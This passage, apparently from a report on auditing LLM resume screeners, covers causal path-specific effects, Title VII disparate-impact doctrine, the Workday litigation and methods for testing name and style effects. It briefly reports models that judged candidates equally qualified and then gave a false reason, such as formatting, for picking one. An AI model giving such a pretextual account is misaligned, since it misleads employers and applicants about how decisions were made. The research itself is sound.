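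She does this twice to get the path-specific effect. The first bridge function reproduces Black applicants' scores at each level of schooling. The second reproduces the first function's average among white applicants, so it reflects white applicants' schooling. She then averages the second function over Black applicants, so the result also reflects Black applicants' neighborhoods. Subtracting Black applicants' actual average score gives the effect that passes through schooling but not through neighborhood.

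This approach requires much more than a set of resumes, still assumes cross-world independence, and recovers only that one path. It is also unstable when the indicators are poor. If the second indicator were right only 51% of the time, the two values of the bridge function would be 500 points apart instead of 17.

*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) covers the case in which the witness is recorded but other common causes are hidden. An auditor worried that family wealth is one of these hidden causes might use parents' occupations and eligibility for free school meals as indicators of it, if she could defend similar conditions for them.

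### Choosing a fallback for each resume graph

Unlike the other problems, hidden ancestry and selection undermine the claim that the gap is an effect of race or sex, so narrower bounds on the split would not help. An auditor facing either problem can still report the gap and an interventional effect, as long as she describes both as comparisons between the groups in her data.

| Why the split fails | Most useful fallback | Result for the example with race, in points |
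|---|---|---|
| Address affects schooling, and the mixed route counts as business necessity | Bounds, or one figure for all routes that start with address | Business necessity 3.98 to 4.06; the group 4.70 |
| Schooling affects address, and the mixed route counts as proxy | Bounds, or one figure for all routes that start with schooling | Business necessity 3.97 to 4.09; the group 4.29 |
| Hidden family background, with mixed routes assigned by their last attribute | Bounds with a sensitivity analysis | Business necessity 3.64 to 4.24 |
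| Hidden family background, address affects schooling, and the mixed route counts as proxy | Indicators of family background, or only the total | Total 6.76; bounds on business necessity −9.56 to 11.04 |
| Childhood address is a witness but is missing from the data | Two indicators of the childhood neighborhood | Depends on the indicators |
| Hidden ancestry | The gap and an interventional effect, described as group comparisons | Gap 6.76; interventional effect through schooling 4.12 |
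| Data only on applicants or current workers | The same, for that pool only | The same figures, for that pool only |

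## Which resume attributes does business necessity cover?

In the running example, we assume that experience is a qualification and a first name is a proxy. A real employer has to show that an attribute is job-related, and many attributes are related to both the job and the applicant's sex or race.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

In Griggs, Duke Power required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test, and both requirements excluded a disproportionate share of Black applicants. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because neither requirement was "significantly related to successful job performance".

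In Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio (1989), the Court made these cases harder to win. Cannery workers in Alaska had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Court held that such statistics were not enough, and that plaintiffs must identify the specific practice responsible. It also required plaintiffs, rather than employers, to persuade the court about the business justification. Congress reversed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for a much narrower doctrine, lays out the sequence that resulted:

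1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose the employer in the running example shortlists everyone who scores at least 72, which is 66.5% of men and 2.5% of women. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally regarded as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate is about 4% of the men's. At step 2 the employer can argue that experience matters, but that doesn't explain why women with long experience usually score 70 and fail. At step 3 the plaintiff can propose removing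 names and lowering the cut-off to 70. If the screener scores a missing name like one that is not male-typical, the employer would then shortlist everyone with long experience, which is 70% of men and 50% of women. The women's rate would still be only 71% of the men's, so the employer would have to justify relying on experience.

The employer can't close the remaining gap by adding points to women's scores, because the 1991 Act forbids adjusting the results of employment tests based on sex or race. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had discarded a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

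### The defense covers a practice, not a path

The statute lets an employer defend a practice, such as using a screener or requiring five years of experience. Several causal paths can run through one practice. If the practice is the whole screener, a good reason for rewarding experience does not defend it, because the screener also rewards names. If the practice is giving weight to first names, the reason for rewarding experience is irrelevant.

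Courts may define the practice broadly. In a lawsuit against the human-resources software company Workday, a federal court treated the use of its "AI recommendation system" on applicants as a single policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). That ruling concerned age discrimination, which falls under a different statute from Title VII. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Query access could weaken a claim that the elements are inseparable, because an auditor who can change only the names on resumes has arguably separated one element from the rest.

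The choice matters most when two paths offset each other. Suppose 94% of the women in the running example had long experience. Men and women would then have almost the same average score, so by that measure the screener as a whole would have no disparate impact. But women would still lose about 5.3 points because of their names. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), an employer's written test disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the Supreme Court did not let the employer use its overall promotion rates as a defense. That test was a separate step that candidates had to pass, though, whereas a name is one influence on a single score.

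An employer that deliberately tells its screener to prefer men's names may be liable for disparate treatment, intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct effect of the protected attribute, but for a text-only screener that effect is always zero. Under their mapping, this employer's conduct would therefore not count as disparate treatment, because the preference for men works through names and the causal graph does not represent intent.

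Intent is harder to prove if the model learned the preference in training and nobody asked for it, so disparate impact is the more natural legal theory. In an earlier ruling in the Workday case, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin found that the applicant had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate.

Yu and colleagues call the proxy path "redlining" and mistakenly treat it as a Title VII doctrine. The term comes from housing and lending. In the 1930s, a federal agency's maps colored many Black neighborhoods red to mark them as poor risks for mortgages, and the main federal laws against redlining today are the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Title VII has no separate rule for proxies, so an applicant has to challenge the use of a proxy either as intentional discrimination or as a practice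 with a disparate impact. "Redlining" is a reasonable informal name for penalizing addresses, but an auditor should not cite it as the legal basis for a finding.

### Business necessity as a set of pathways

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim represent business necessity as a set of variables whose use is justified. The indirect effect must be zero if the mediators are outside the set, and the spurious effect must be zero if the confounders are. With a more detailed graph, the auditor in the running example could put experience in the set and leave names out, and the screener would then fail because of its proxy effect.

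This definition does not limit the size of effects that run through variables in the set. If the screener gave 40 points for long experience instead of 20, the business-necessity effect would rise from 4.02 points to 8.02, and all of it would be permissible.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, add the missing limit. They consider a binary outcome, a score that estimates its probability, and a decision made by applying a cut-off to the score. They define the "margin complement" as the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. For example, an applicant who scores 0.51 and passes a cut-off of 0.5 has a margin complement of 0.49. They sort pathways into three categories.

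| Status of the pathway | Its effect on the score | Extra effect from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Outside business necessity | Must be zero | Must be zero |
| Weak business necessity | Must equal its effect on the real outcome | Must be zero |
| Strong business necessity | Must equal its effect on the real outcome | Can be anything |

In the running example, each score can be read as the predicted percentage chance that an applicant would do well in the job. If 60% of people with long experience actually do well and 50% of the others do, the real effect along this path is 10 × 0.20 = 2 points, because 70% of men and 50% of women have long experience. The screener's effect is 4.02 points, so the path fails both versions of business necessity even though experience is job-related.

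Suppose instead that experience really is worth as much as the screener assumes, and that the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 60. The effect on the score is still 4.02 points, but the effect on the shortlisting rate is 20 percentage points. The cut-off therefore adds about 16 points, which the strong version allows and the weak version doesn't. An employer could satisfy the weak version with a lottery in which each applicant's chance of selection equals their score, but few employers would want to hire this way.

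Plečko and Bareinboim's own hiring example is more extreme. Human recruiters had hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A company builds a score that predicts these rates from sex alone and hires everyone with a score of at least 50%. It hires every man and no women, so the gap in hiring rates grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

These definitions assume the standard fairness model and cover whole categories of effects (direct, indirect and spurious). Applying them to experience alone, as above, also requires the split within the mediators to be identified. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under their model, the best possible prediction of the outcome shows the same effect along each pathway as the outcome itself. This guarantee doesn't extend to an LLM screener, because nobody trained it to predict how this employer's workers perform.

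The definitions also depend on which outcome is treated as the true one, which in the hiring example is whether human recruiters hired the person. If those recruiters overvalued experience, a score that overvalues it equally would pass. Passing is more meaningful if the outcome is job performance, although supervisors' ratings can be biased too.

### Evidence that a qualification deserves its weight

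Griggs shows that a path through a conventional qualification can be unlawful. Duke Power's education requirement affected Black applicants along the path from race to schooling to hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

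The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, an official Q&A on the 1978 guidelines, covers three types of evidence that a selection procedure is valid. Criterion-related validity means that people who do better on the procedure also do better in the job. Content validity means that the procedure is a representative sample of the job's tasks, like a typing test for a typist. Construct validity means that the procedure measures an underlying trait that the job requires.

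For a resume screener, a criterion study would compare scores with later performance. The employer sees performance only for the people it hires, so the study provides little evidence about applicants the screener rejected. The study also tests the screener as a whole, so in the running example the scores could predict performance quite well because experience matters, even if names contribute nothing. To justify the 20 points for experience, the employer needs to know how much experience itself improves performance in this job.

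Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined the more basic question of whether models prefer a candidate with more of the qualifications in the job description. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and used two LLMs to write the resumes. Each base resume met every required qualification. The researchers made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. They asked nine models, released in 2024 and 2025, to choose between two resumes or abstain.

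When the resumes differed by one qualification, the share of correct choices ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending partly on which LLM had written the resumes. With three differences, the range was 73% to 99%. Most errors were abstentions. The median model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65%. Accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average on anonymized real resumes from Reddit than on the synthetic resumes.

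Castleman and colleagues also made resume pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, such as a name or an award from a professional association for a particular group. The correct response was to abstain, which most models did less than 90% of the time. Awards and affiliations generally led to more errors than names did. Models sometimes correctly described the candidates as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting.

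These tests can reveal that a screener is unreliable, but they can't establish business necessity. They check only which resume ranks higher, so a screener that gives 2 points for experience and one that gives 20 could both pass. They also treat whatever the job description requires as relevant. Duke Power could have listed a high school diploma as a requirement, and a screener that enforced it would have scored well. Castleman and colleagues describe good performance on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity.

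### Attributes with two roles

Castleman and colleagues assume that each attribute is either relevant to the job or irrelevant, but many lines on a real resume contain both relevant and irrelevant information.

A degree from a women's college is a qualification, but the college's name also reveals the applicant's sex. Suppose a screener gives 20 points for a degree from a mixed college and 17 for one from an equally good women's college. Educational quality can't explain the 3-point difference, so it belongs to the proxy path. If 5% of the women in the pool attended such colleges, this lowers women's average score by only 0.15 points. An auditor who looks only at averages could dismiss the effect, although each of those women loses 3 points. The calculation depends on someone judging the two colleges to be equally good for the job.

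A **career gap** often reduces total experience, which the screener may legitimately count. It can also suggest that the applicant has had children or been ill. Suppose two applicants each have eight years of experience, but one took two years off in the middle. If the screener scores that applicant lower, total experience cannot be the reason. The employer would need a separate justification, such as evidence that skills in this field go out of date quickly.

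A gap also reduces experience, so it creates a mixed route. If the effect through experience counts as business necessity and the gap's direct effect counts as proxy, then the gap is a recanting witness and the split is not identified.

**A second language** often suggests national origin, which Title VII also protects. Spanish is a qualification for a job serving Spanish-speaking customers, but in a job that never uses it, it may be only a proxy for origin. Castleman and colleagues found a hint of this in their forced-choice tests, where differences in selection rates between demographic groups were smaller, or reversed, for a sales job that required German. Wording matters too, because "native speaker" indicates origin more strongly than "fluent" does, without necessarily indicating greater ability.

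An employer may use a **postcode** to favor workers who live nearby, expecting them to be more punctual or stay in the job longer. But a postcode indicates an applicant's neighborhood as well as their commuting time. If two postcodes are equally far from the workplace, one mostly Black and the other mostly white, distance can't explain a preference between them. A preference for short commutes can also have a disparate impact, so the employer would need evidence that commuting time affects performance or turnover. The employer could instead ask every applicant whether they can arrive by the start of the shift.

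In each case, the auditor has to separate the attribute's job-related content from the rest, which a single label for the whole attribute can't do. If "college" is in the business-necessity set, the 3 points a candidate loses for attending a women's college become permissible along with the 20 points gained for a degree.

### Do path effects help to decide a case?

A critic could reasonably say that a path-based definition replaces a legal defense with a label on a graph. Even if a path passes the strong version of business necessity, the employer may still lose at step 3, where the question is whether another practice would work equally well with less impact. The size of the path effect doesn't show whether such a practice exists. For instance, a short work-sample test might predict performance as well as years of experience do, with a smaller gap between groups.

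The legal process also assigns burdens of proof, which a causal definition does not. Suppose unmeasured family wealth prevents the auditor from telling how much of the gap comes from schooling and how much from address. The causal analysis then leaves the answer unknown, but the result in court could depend on which side had to prove the disputed point. The plaintiff has to prove that the practice caused the disparity, so doubt about causation helps the employer. The employer has to prove business necessity, so doubt about whether schooling matters for the job helps the plaintiff.

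Plečko and Bareinboim would reply that causal models give lawyers and computer scientists a common language. Citing a 2015 Supreme Court housing case, they point out that plaintiffs already have to demonstrate "a strong causal connection" between a practice and a disparity.

This reply is convincing if path effects are treated as evidence that doesn't settle the legal question. In the running example, the proxy effect would help show that the screener itself causes some of the gap. It would also suggest an alternative, which is to remove names. But job-relatedness still requires evidence about the job, and a court could find the whole screener unlawful even if most of the gap runs through experience.

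### State rules on proxies

Illinois House Bill 3773, effective January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions, or "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". In the commuting example, an employer could argue that it used the zip code as a proxy for travel time, not race. But if its screener disadvantaged Black applicants, the ban on discriminatory effects could still apply.

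California's Civil Rights Council defines a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act" in its rules on automated-decision systems, which took effect in October 2025. Under this definition, a characteristic can be a proxy even if it is relevant to the job. If the pool in the running example is half men and half women, the correlation with sex is 0.90 for a male-typical name and 0.20 for long experience. The name is clearly a proxy, and experience probably isn't, but the rules give no numerical threshold.

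A women's college is a proxy under this definition, regardless of how good its education is. But California's rules forbid discriminatory selection criteria "subject to any available defense", so an auditor there should not assume that every use of a proxy is unlawful.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department says the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion helps implement that order. The office argues that business necessity requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It presumes that employment practices are job-related and says plaintiffs must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices.

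On this reading, the employer in the running example could easily defend its use of experience by arguing that rewarding experience is plainly rational and that the difference in experience between men and women arose before anyone applied. Its use of names would be harder to defend, because employers can still be liable under the opinion for arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". The effect through the proxy path could therefore become the main part of the gap that an applicant can challenge.

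The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also rejects the EEOC's demand for validation studies as "inconsistent with Title VII's business-necessity defense", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The National Women's Law Center disagrees with the opinion's approach. Its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) credits disparate-impact liability with pushing employers to adopt more rigorous selection standards, and argues that the administration is denying workers the chance to question whether policies are justified.

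The EEOC is also withdrawing its own guidance. It projected final action in November 2026 on its plan to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the commission voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

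The June opinion left the regulations in place. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer quoted by SHRM, pointed out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

### The Workday case

Mobley v. Workday tests how such claims work against AI screening software. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools, which match and rank job applicants for many employers, discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. The legal questions do not depend on whether the tools use a language model.

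On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example.

That part of the ruling doesn't establish that screening on career gaps is unlawful. The dispute was about whether the plaintiff had permission to add these allegations to her complaint (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday had not challenged whether the allegations were sufficient, according to a discussion from the law firm Duane Morris.

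Workday denies the claims and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if true, this would not settle the case. The education requirement in Griggs didn't refer to race either, and a career gap can affect a measure of qualifications even if the software receives no information about the applicant's health.

An earlier ruling made it harder for the plaintiffs to get evidence about how the tools behave and who applied. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers had told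 the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

Age claims remain in the case for now. Judge Lin ruled earlier in 2026 that the federal age-discrimination statute covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On November 10, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the challenged features came from two companies, used different training data, and worked differently depending on each customer's settings. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyze age because the data from discovery did not include it.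 The court has not ruled on these arguments, and Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

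## Can an auditor change one attribute and nothing else?

The calculations so far rely on two kinds of change, each meant to alter one thing and leave everything else alone. The auditor edits a resume to measure how a screener responds to names, and she imagines the same applicant as a man instead of a woman to define the effect of sex. An edit can alter more than one thing because words carry several signals at once. The imagined change can fail because it may be unclear what "everything else" includes.

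### Different wordings of one attribute

The running example has a single score for all male-typical names, but real names can score differently. Suppose that, on resumes with short experience, "Greg" scores 55, "Jamal" scores 51, and a female-typical name scores 50. If three quarters of the men with male-typical names have names like Greg and the rest have names like Jamal, the average is 54, as in the example. But an auditor who tests only Greg will report an effect of 5 points, and one who tests only Jamal will report 1 point.

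Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, relate this problem to a standard condition in causal inference called treatment variation irrelevance, which requires all versions of a treatment to have the same effect. Here, the versions are different wordings of one attribute value. If the condition fails, "the effect of a male-typical name" has no single value. Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the literature. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across versions, or find a meaningful average across versions.

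Averaging works well for path-specific effects, because the applicants themselves supply the weights. Let g(b, v) be the average score of a resume with experience b and the exact name v. Then

f(b, r) = Σ g(b, v) P(v | r)

where the sum runs over the names in category r, and P(v | r) is how common each name is among the relevant applicants. For the proxy path, these are men when the auditor is adding male applicants' names and women when she is using women's own names. Drawing real names from applicant data, as in the simulation described earlier, gives the right weights automatically. Picking names because they are strongly typical of a group does not, and will usually exaggerate the difference between the names that real applicants have.

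With only one name per group, an auditor also can't tell a group effect from a peculiarity of that name, as Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. If the scores of names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2.8 points with one name per group, 1.3 with five and 0.4 with fifty. Submitting more resumes with the same names doesn't reduce this error.

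The auditor also has to keep the rest of the resume consistent. If she changes "Emily" to "Greg" but leaves a women's college or an email address containing "emily", the screener may respond to the mismatch. If she changes those details too, she measures the combined effect of several proxies.

### What a name carries

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM decisions on profiles that differ only in name, using 30 names that cover three racial or ethnic groups and both sexes. The paper also reports tests of what people and models infer from names. Ten volunteers rated every name with no profile attached, and they identified the intended race every time and the intended gender in 97% of ratings.

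The volunteers also inferred socioeconomic status and birthplace from the names. They rated Black-coded names as lower in socioeconomic status 56% of the time, and never did so for White-coded names. They took 95% of Hispanic-coded names, and none of the others, to belong to someone born abroad. Black-coded names averaged 3.01 for familiarity, and the other two groups averaged 3.95. White-coded names were slightly harder to pronounce than the rest. The researchers recruited this convenience sample themselves, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public.

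Four language models recognized the intended race just as reliably, but disagreed about class. One rated 93% of Black-coded names as lower status, and another rated none that way. Morla and colleagues conclude that any disparity their benchmark finds is a response to the whole bundle of signals. They don't interpret any result for Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race, because those names strongly signal national origin.

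How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. The proxy path through names includes every effect a name has on the screener's output, whether the cause is race, class or unfamiliar spelling. If Black applicants lose 4 points through their names, the auditor can report that loss without knowing which signal caused it, but she can't conclude that the screener responds to race as such. To test that, she would have to compare names that differ in race but match in perceived class. That comparison could understate the harm to real applicants, whose names aren't matched for class.

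A model that associates a name with a group doesn't necessarily use the association. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), eight models divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for each of a set of Chilean surnames. Seven put more points on high status for surnames typical of the elite than for common surnames. Elite surnames are also rarer, so the study included rare surnames with no elite association, and all eight models gave the elite surnames more high-status points than these.

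The same surnames had little effect on decisions about identical applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less precise but showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with any surname 2.7 to 5.8 points lower than profiles without one, depending on the type of surname. A resume without a name is therefore not necessarily a neutral baseline, and an auditor who wants to know the effect of removing names has to test it.

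### Different cues for the same group

An auditor who wants to signal that an applicant is Black could use a name, an explicit statement or a dialect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether such cues are interchangeable. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signaled the user's race or gender through first names, explicit labels or earlier conversations with the model, and some signaled race through African American Vernacular English. They measured how much each cue changed the model's response compared with the same prompt without a cue, and checked whether different cues changed the responses to the same prompts in the same way.

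| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversation histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversation histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The type of cue affected responses more than the group it signaled. Responses to Black and White cues of the same type had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group.

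The direction of bias was unstable too. Three models and three kinds of advice make nine combinations, and in eight of them at least two cues gave clearly opposite racial differences. The same was true of gender. An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. (The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error.)

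These were requests for advice, and a resume screener may behave differently. But the results fit with path-specific effects, which treat each cue as a separate proxy. A screener could both take 4 points from applicants with Black-coded names and add 1 point for a certain style of writing. Reporting either figure as "the effect of race" would be a mistake. To combine them, the auditor needs to know how common each cue is on real resumes, and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

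### Rewriting a resume twice

Replacing a name changes one line, but an attribute like tone runs through the whole document, so auditors may ask an LLM to rewrite the resume. The LLM will often change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they asked it to change. They were studying reward models, which score an LLM's responses during training, but the same problem applies to any system that scores text.

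They rewrite the text a second time, changing the attribute back, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a screener responds to assertive writing. Assertive writing actually raises the score by 3 points, and typos lower it by 5. She starts with an assertive resume that contains typos.

| Document | Style | Typos | Score |
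|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Assertive | Yes | 60 |
| Rewrite | Modest | No | 62 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Assertive | No | 65 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that assertive writing lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, an increase of 3 points. The auditor still needs applicant data to find how much this effect contributes to the proxy path. If 60% of men and 40% of women write assertively, the difference in style adds 0.6 points to the gap between their average scores, assuming that style does not interact with anything else.

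Errors from single rewrites can also cancel out across a pool of resumes. When the auditor starts with a modest resume that contains typos, correcting them raises the assertive version's score instead, and she finds a gain of 8 points. The average of −2 and 8 is 3. The errors cancel only if typos are equally common in both styles and the auditor rewrites equal numbers of each.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to change whether it began with a vowel. The first letter should have had no effect on the score. One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it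 has no effect. As they increased the number of typos, the estimate from single rewrites got steadily worse, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose that GPT-4o, when asked for assertive writing, also claims that the applicant led a team, and that this claim adds 4 points to the score. The last score in the table becomes 69, and the estimated effect is 7 points instead of 3. The estimate would then include the effect of invented experience as well as style, so an auditor has to read a sample of the rewrites to catch such additions.

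The second assumption is that the unintended changes don't change how much the attribute affects the score. If assertive writing were worth 3 points on a clean resume but only 1 on a resume with typos, the method would still give 3, which is right for the rewritten resumes but wrong for the submitted ones that had typos.

### Comparing with a harmless edit

Even a perfectly targeted edit may change the output for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites an audit of two commercial personality-prediction tools used in hiring, whose results shifted with irrelevant changes such as the resume's file format.

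If a model changes its answers when an auditor changes a person's gender, that may not be evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and had one sentence paraphrased instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable.

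They therefore propose comparing each targeted edit with a harmless one of similar size. Size matters because bigger edits change more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. A name swap affects only a few words, so comparing it with a heavy paraphrase would make the swap look harmless.

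With this baseline, Yang and colleagues revisited a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant. All five involved exaggerated, expressive language and the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. Rerunning the same prompt was a much weaker check because it measures only the randomness in the output. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded that randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. None of the 14 demographic differences they tested on a benchmark of high-stakes decisions was significant, though some of the raw effects were large.

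The method can detect obvious effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. However, a change rate no higher than the baseline doesn't prove that an attribute has no effect. The medical tests had only 100 cases each, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high.

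A more serious limitation for a hiring audit is that the share of answers that change ignores the direction of the changes, which a path-specific effect depends on. Suppose a female-typical name changes the decision on 15 out of 100 resumes, turning 14 acceptances into rejections and one rejection into an acceptance, while a paraphrase changes 14 decisions, seven in each direction. The two edits change almost the same share of decisions, but the name lowers the acceptance rate by 13 percentage points and the paraphrase leaves it unchanged.

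Yang and colleagues also have a method for this case, which estimates the average shift in one direction. They tested it by asking Qwen3-32B to identify the profession in short biographies of professors and nurses. Making a biography female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, but it changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most biographies were far from the point where the answer would change.

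They measured this shift from the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. If the screener returns a score from 0 to 100, an auditor can use the average score instead. For names, a good harmless edit is to replace one male-typical name with another. This changes about as much text as the real test and shows how much scores vary between names within a group.

### Proxies missing from the list

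An auditor can test only the attributes she thinks of. Webster recalls Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from ten years of the company's resumes to penalize the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Designers who had removed only names and a sex field would have missed this penalty.

Writing style is harder to list because no single word carries it. Young and Matthews cite research in which nine models could recover demographic information from the prose of resumes with identifying details removed, and other research in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. Asking a screener to guess the applicant's race won't reliably reveal this influence. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, but its responses varied more with dialect than the other two models' did. Readability also predicted the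 response in all nine combinations of model and task, even after accounting for race.

Measuring the total effect of the missing proxies is easier than identifying them. In a text-only screener, an estimated direct effect points to text that nobody coded. If the gap were 10.88 points and a sound analysis attributed 8.88 of them to experience and names, the other 2 would come from something else on the resume.

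To test whether that something is style, the auditor could remove the names, have an LLM rewrite every resume in the same style, and put the names back. If the unexplained part of the gap fell to 0.5 points, style would be a plausible explanation for the other 1.5. But she would have to check that the rewriting had preserved each applicant's qualifications and had not improved one group's resumes more in other ways. She would also have to decide whether style is relevant to the job.

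### Is the same applicant possible with another sex or race?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that audit studies, criteria for algorithmic fairness and US law all use a causal notion of discrimination, in which discrimination occurs when someone would have received a different outcome had they belonged to another group. The second kind of change raises the question of whether race can be a cause in this sense. Better editing can't answer that question, and statisticians have long argued about it. Paul Holland held that an attribute can't be a cause, because nobody could change it and still have the same unit to study. Pearl and others reply that a cause can be well defined even if nobody can manipulate it.

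Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, considers this the wrong argument to have. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. The sketch treats race as something that can change while the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this reduces race to its outward signs. In her view, racial categories are products of history, including slavery, immigration law and segregation, and they affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so no two people can differ only in race.

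Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument about causal graphs. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what makes someone Catholic, not effects of a separate Catholic trait. In the same way, they argue, the pattern of more men than women choosing mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department therefore wrongly presents part of the category as one of its effects.

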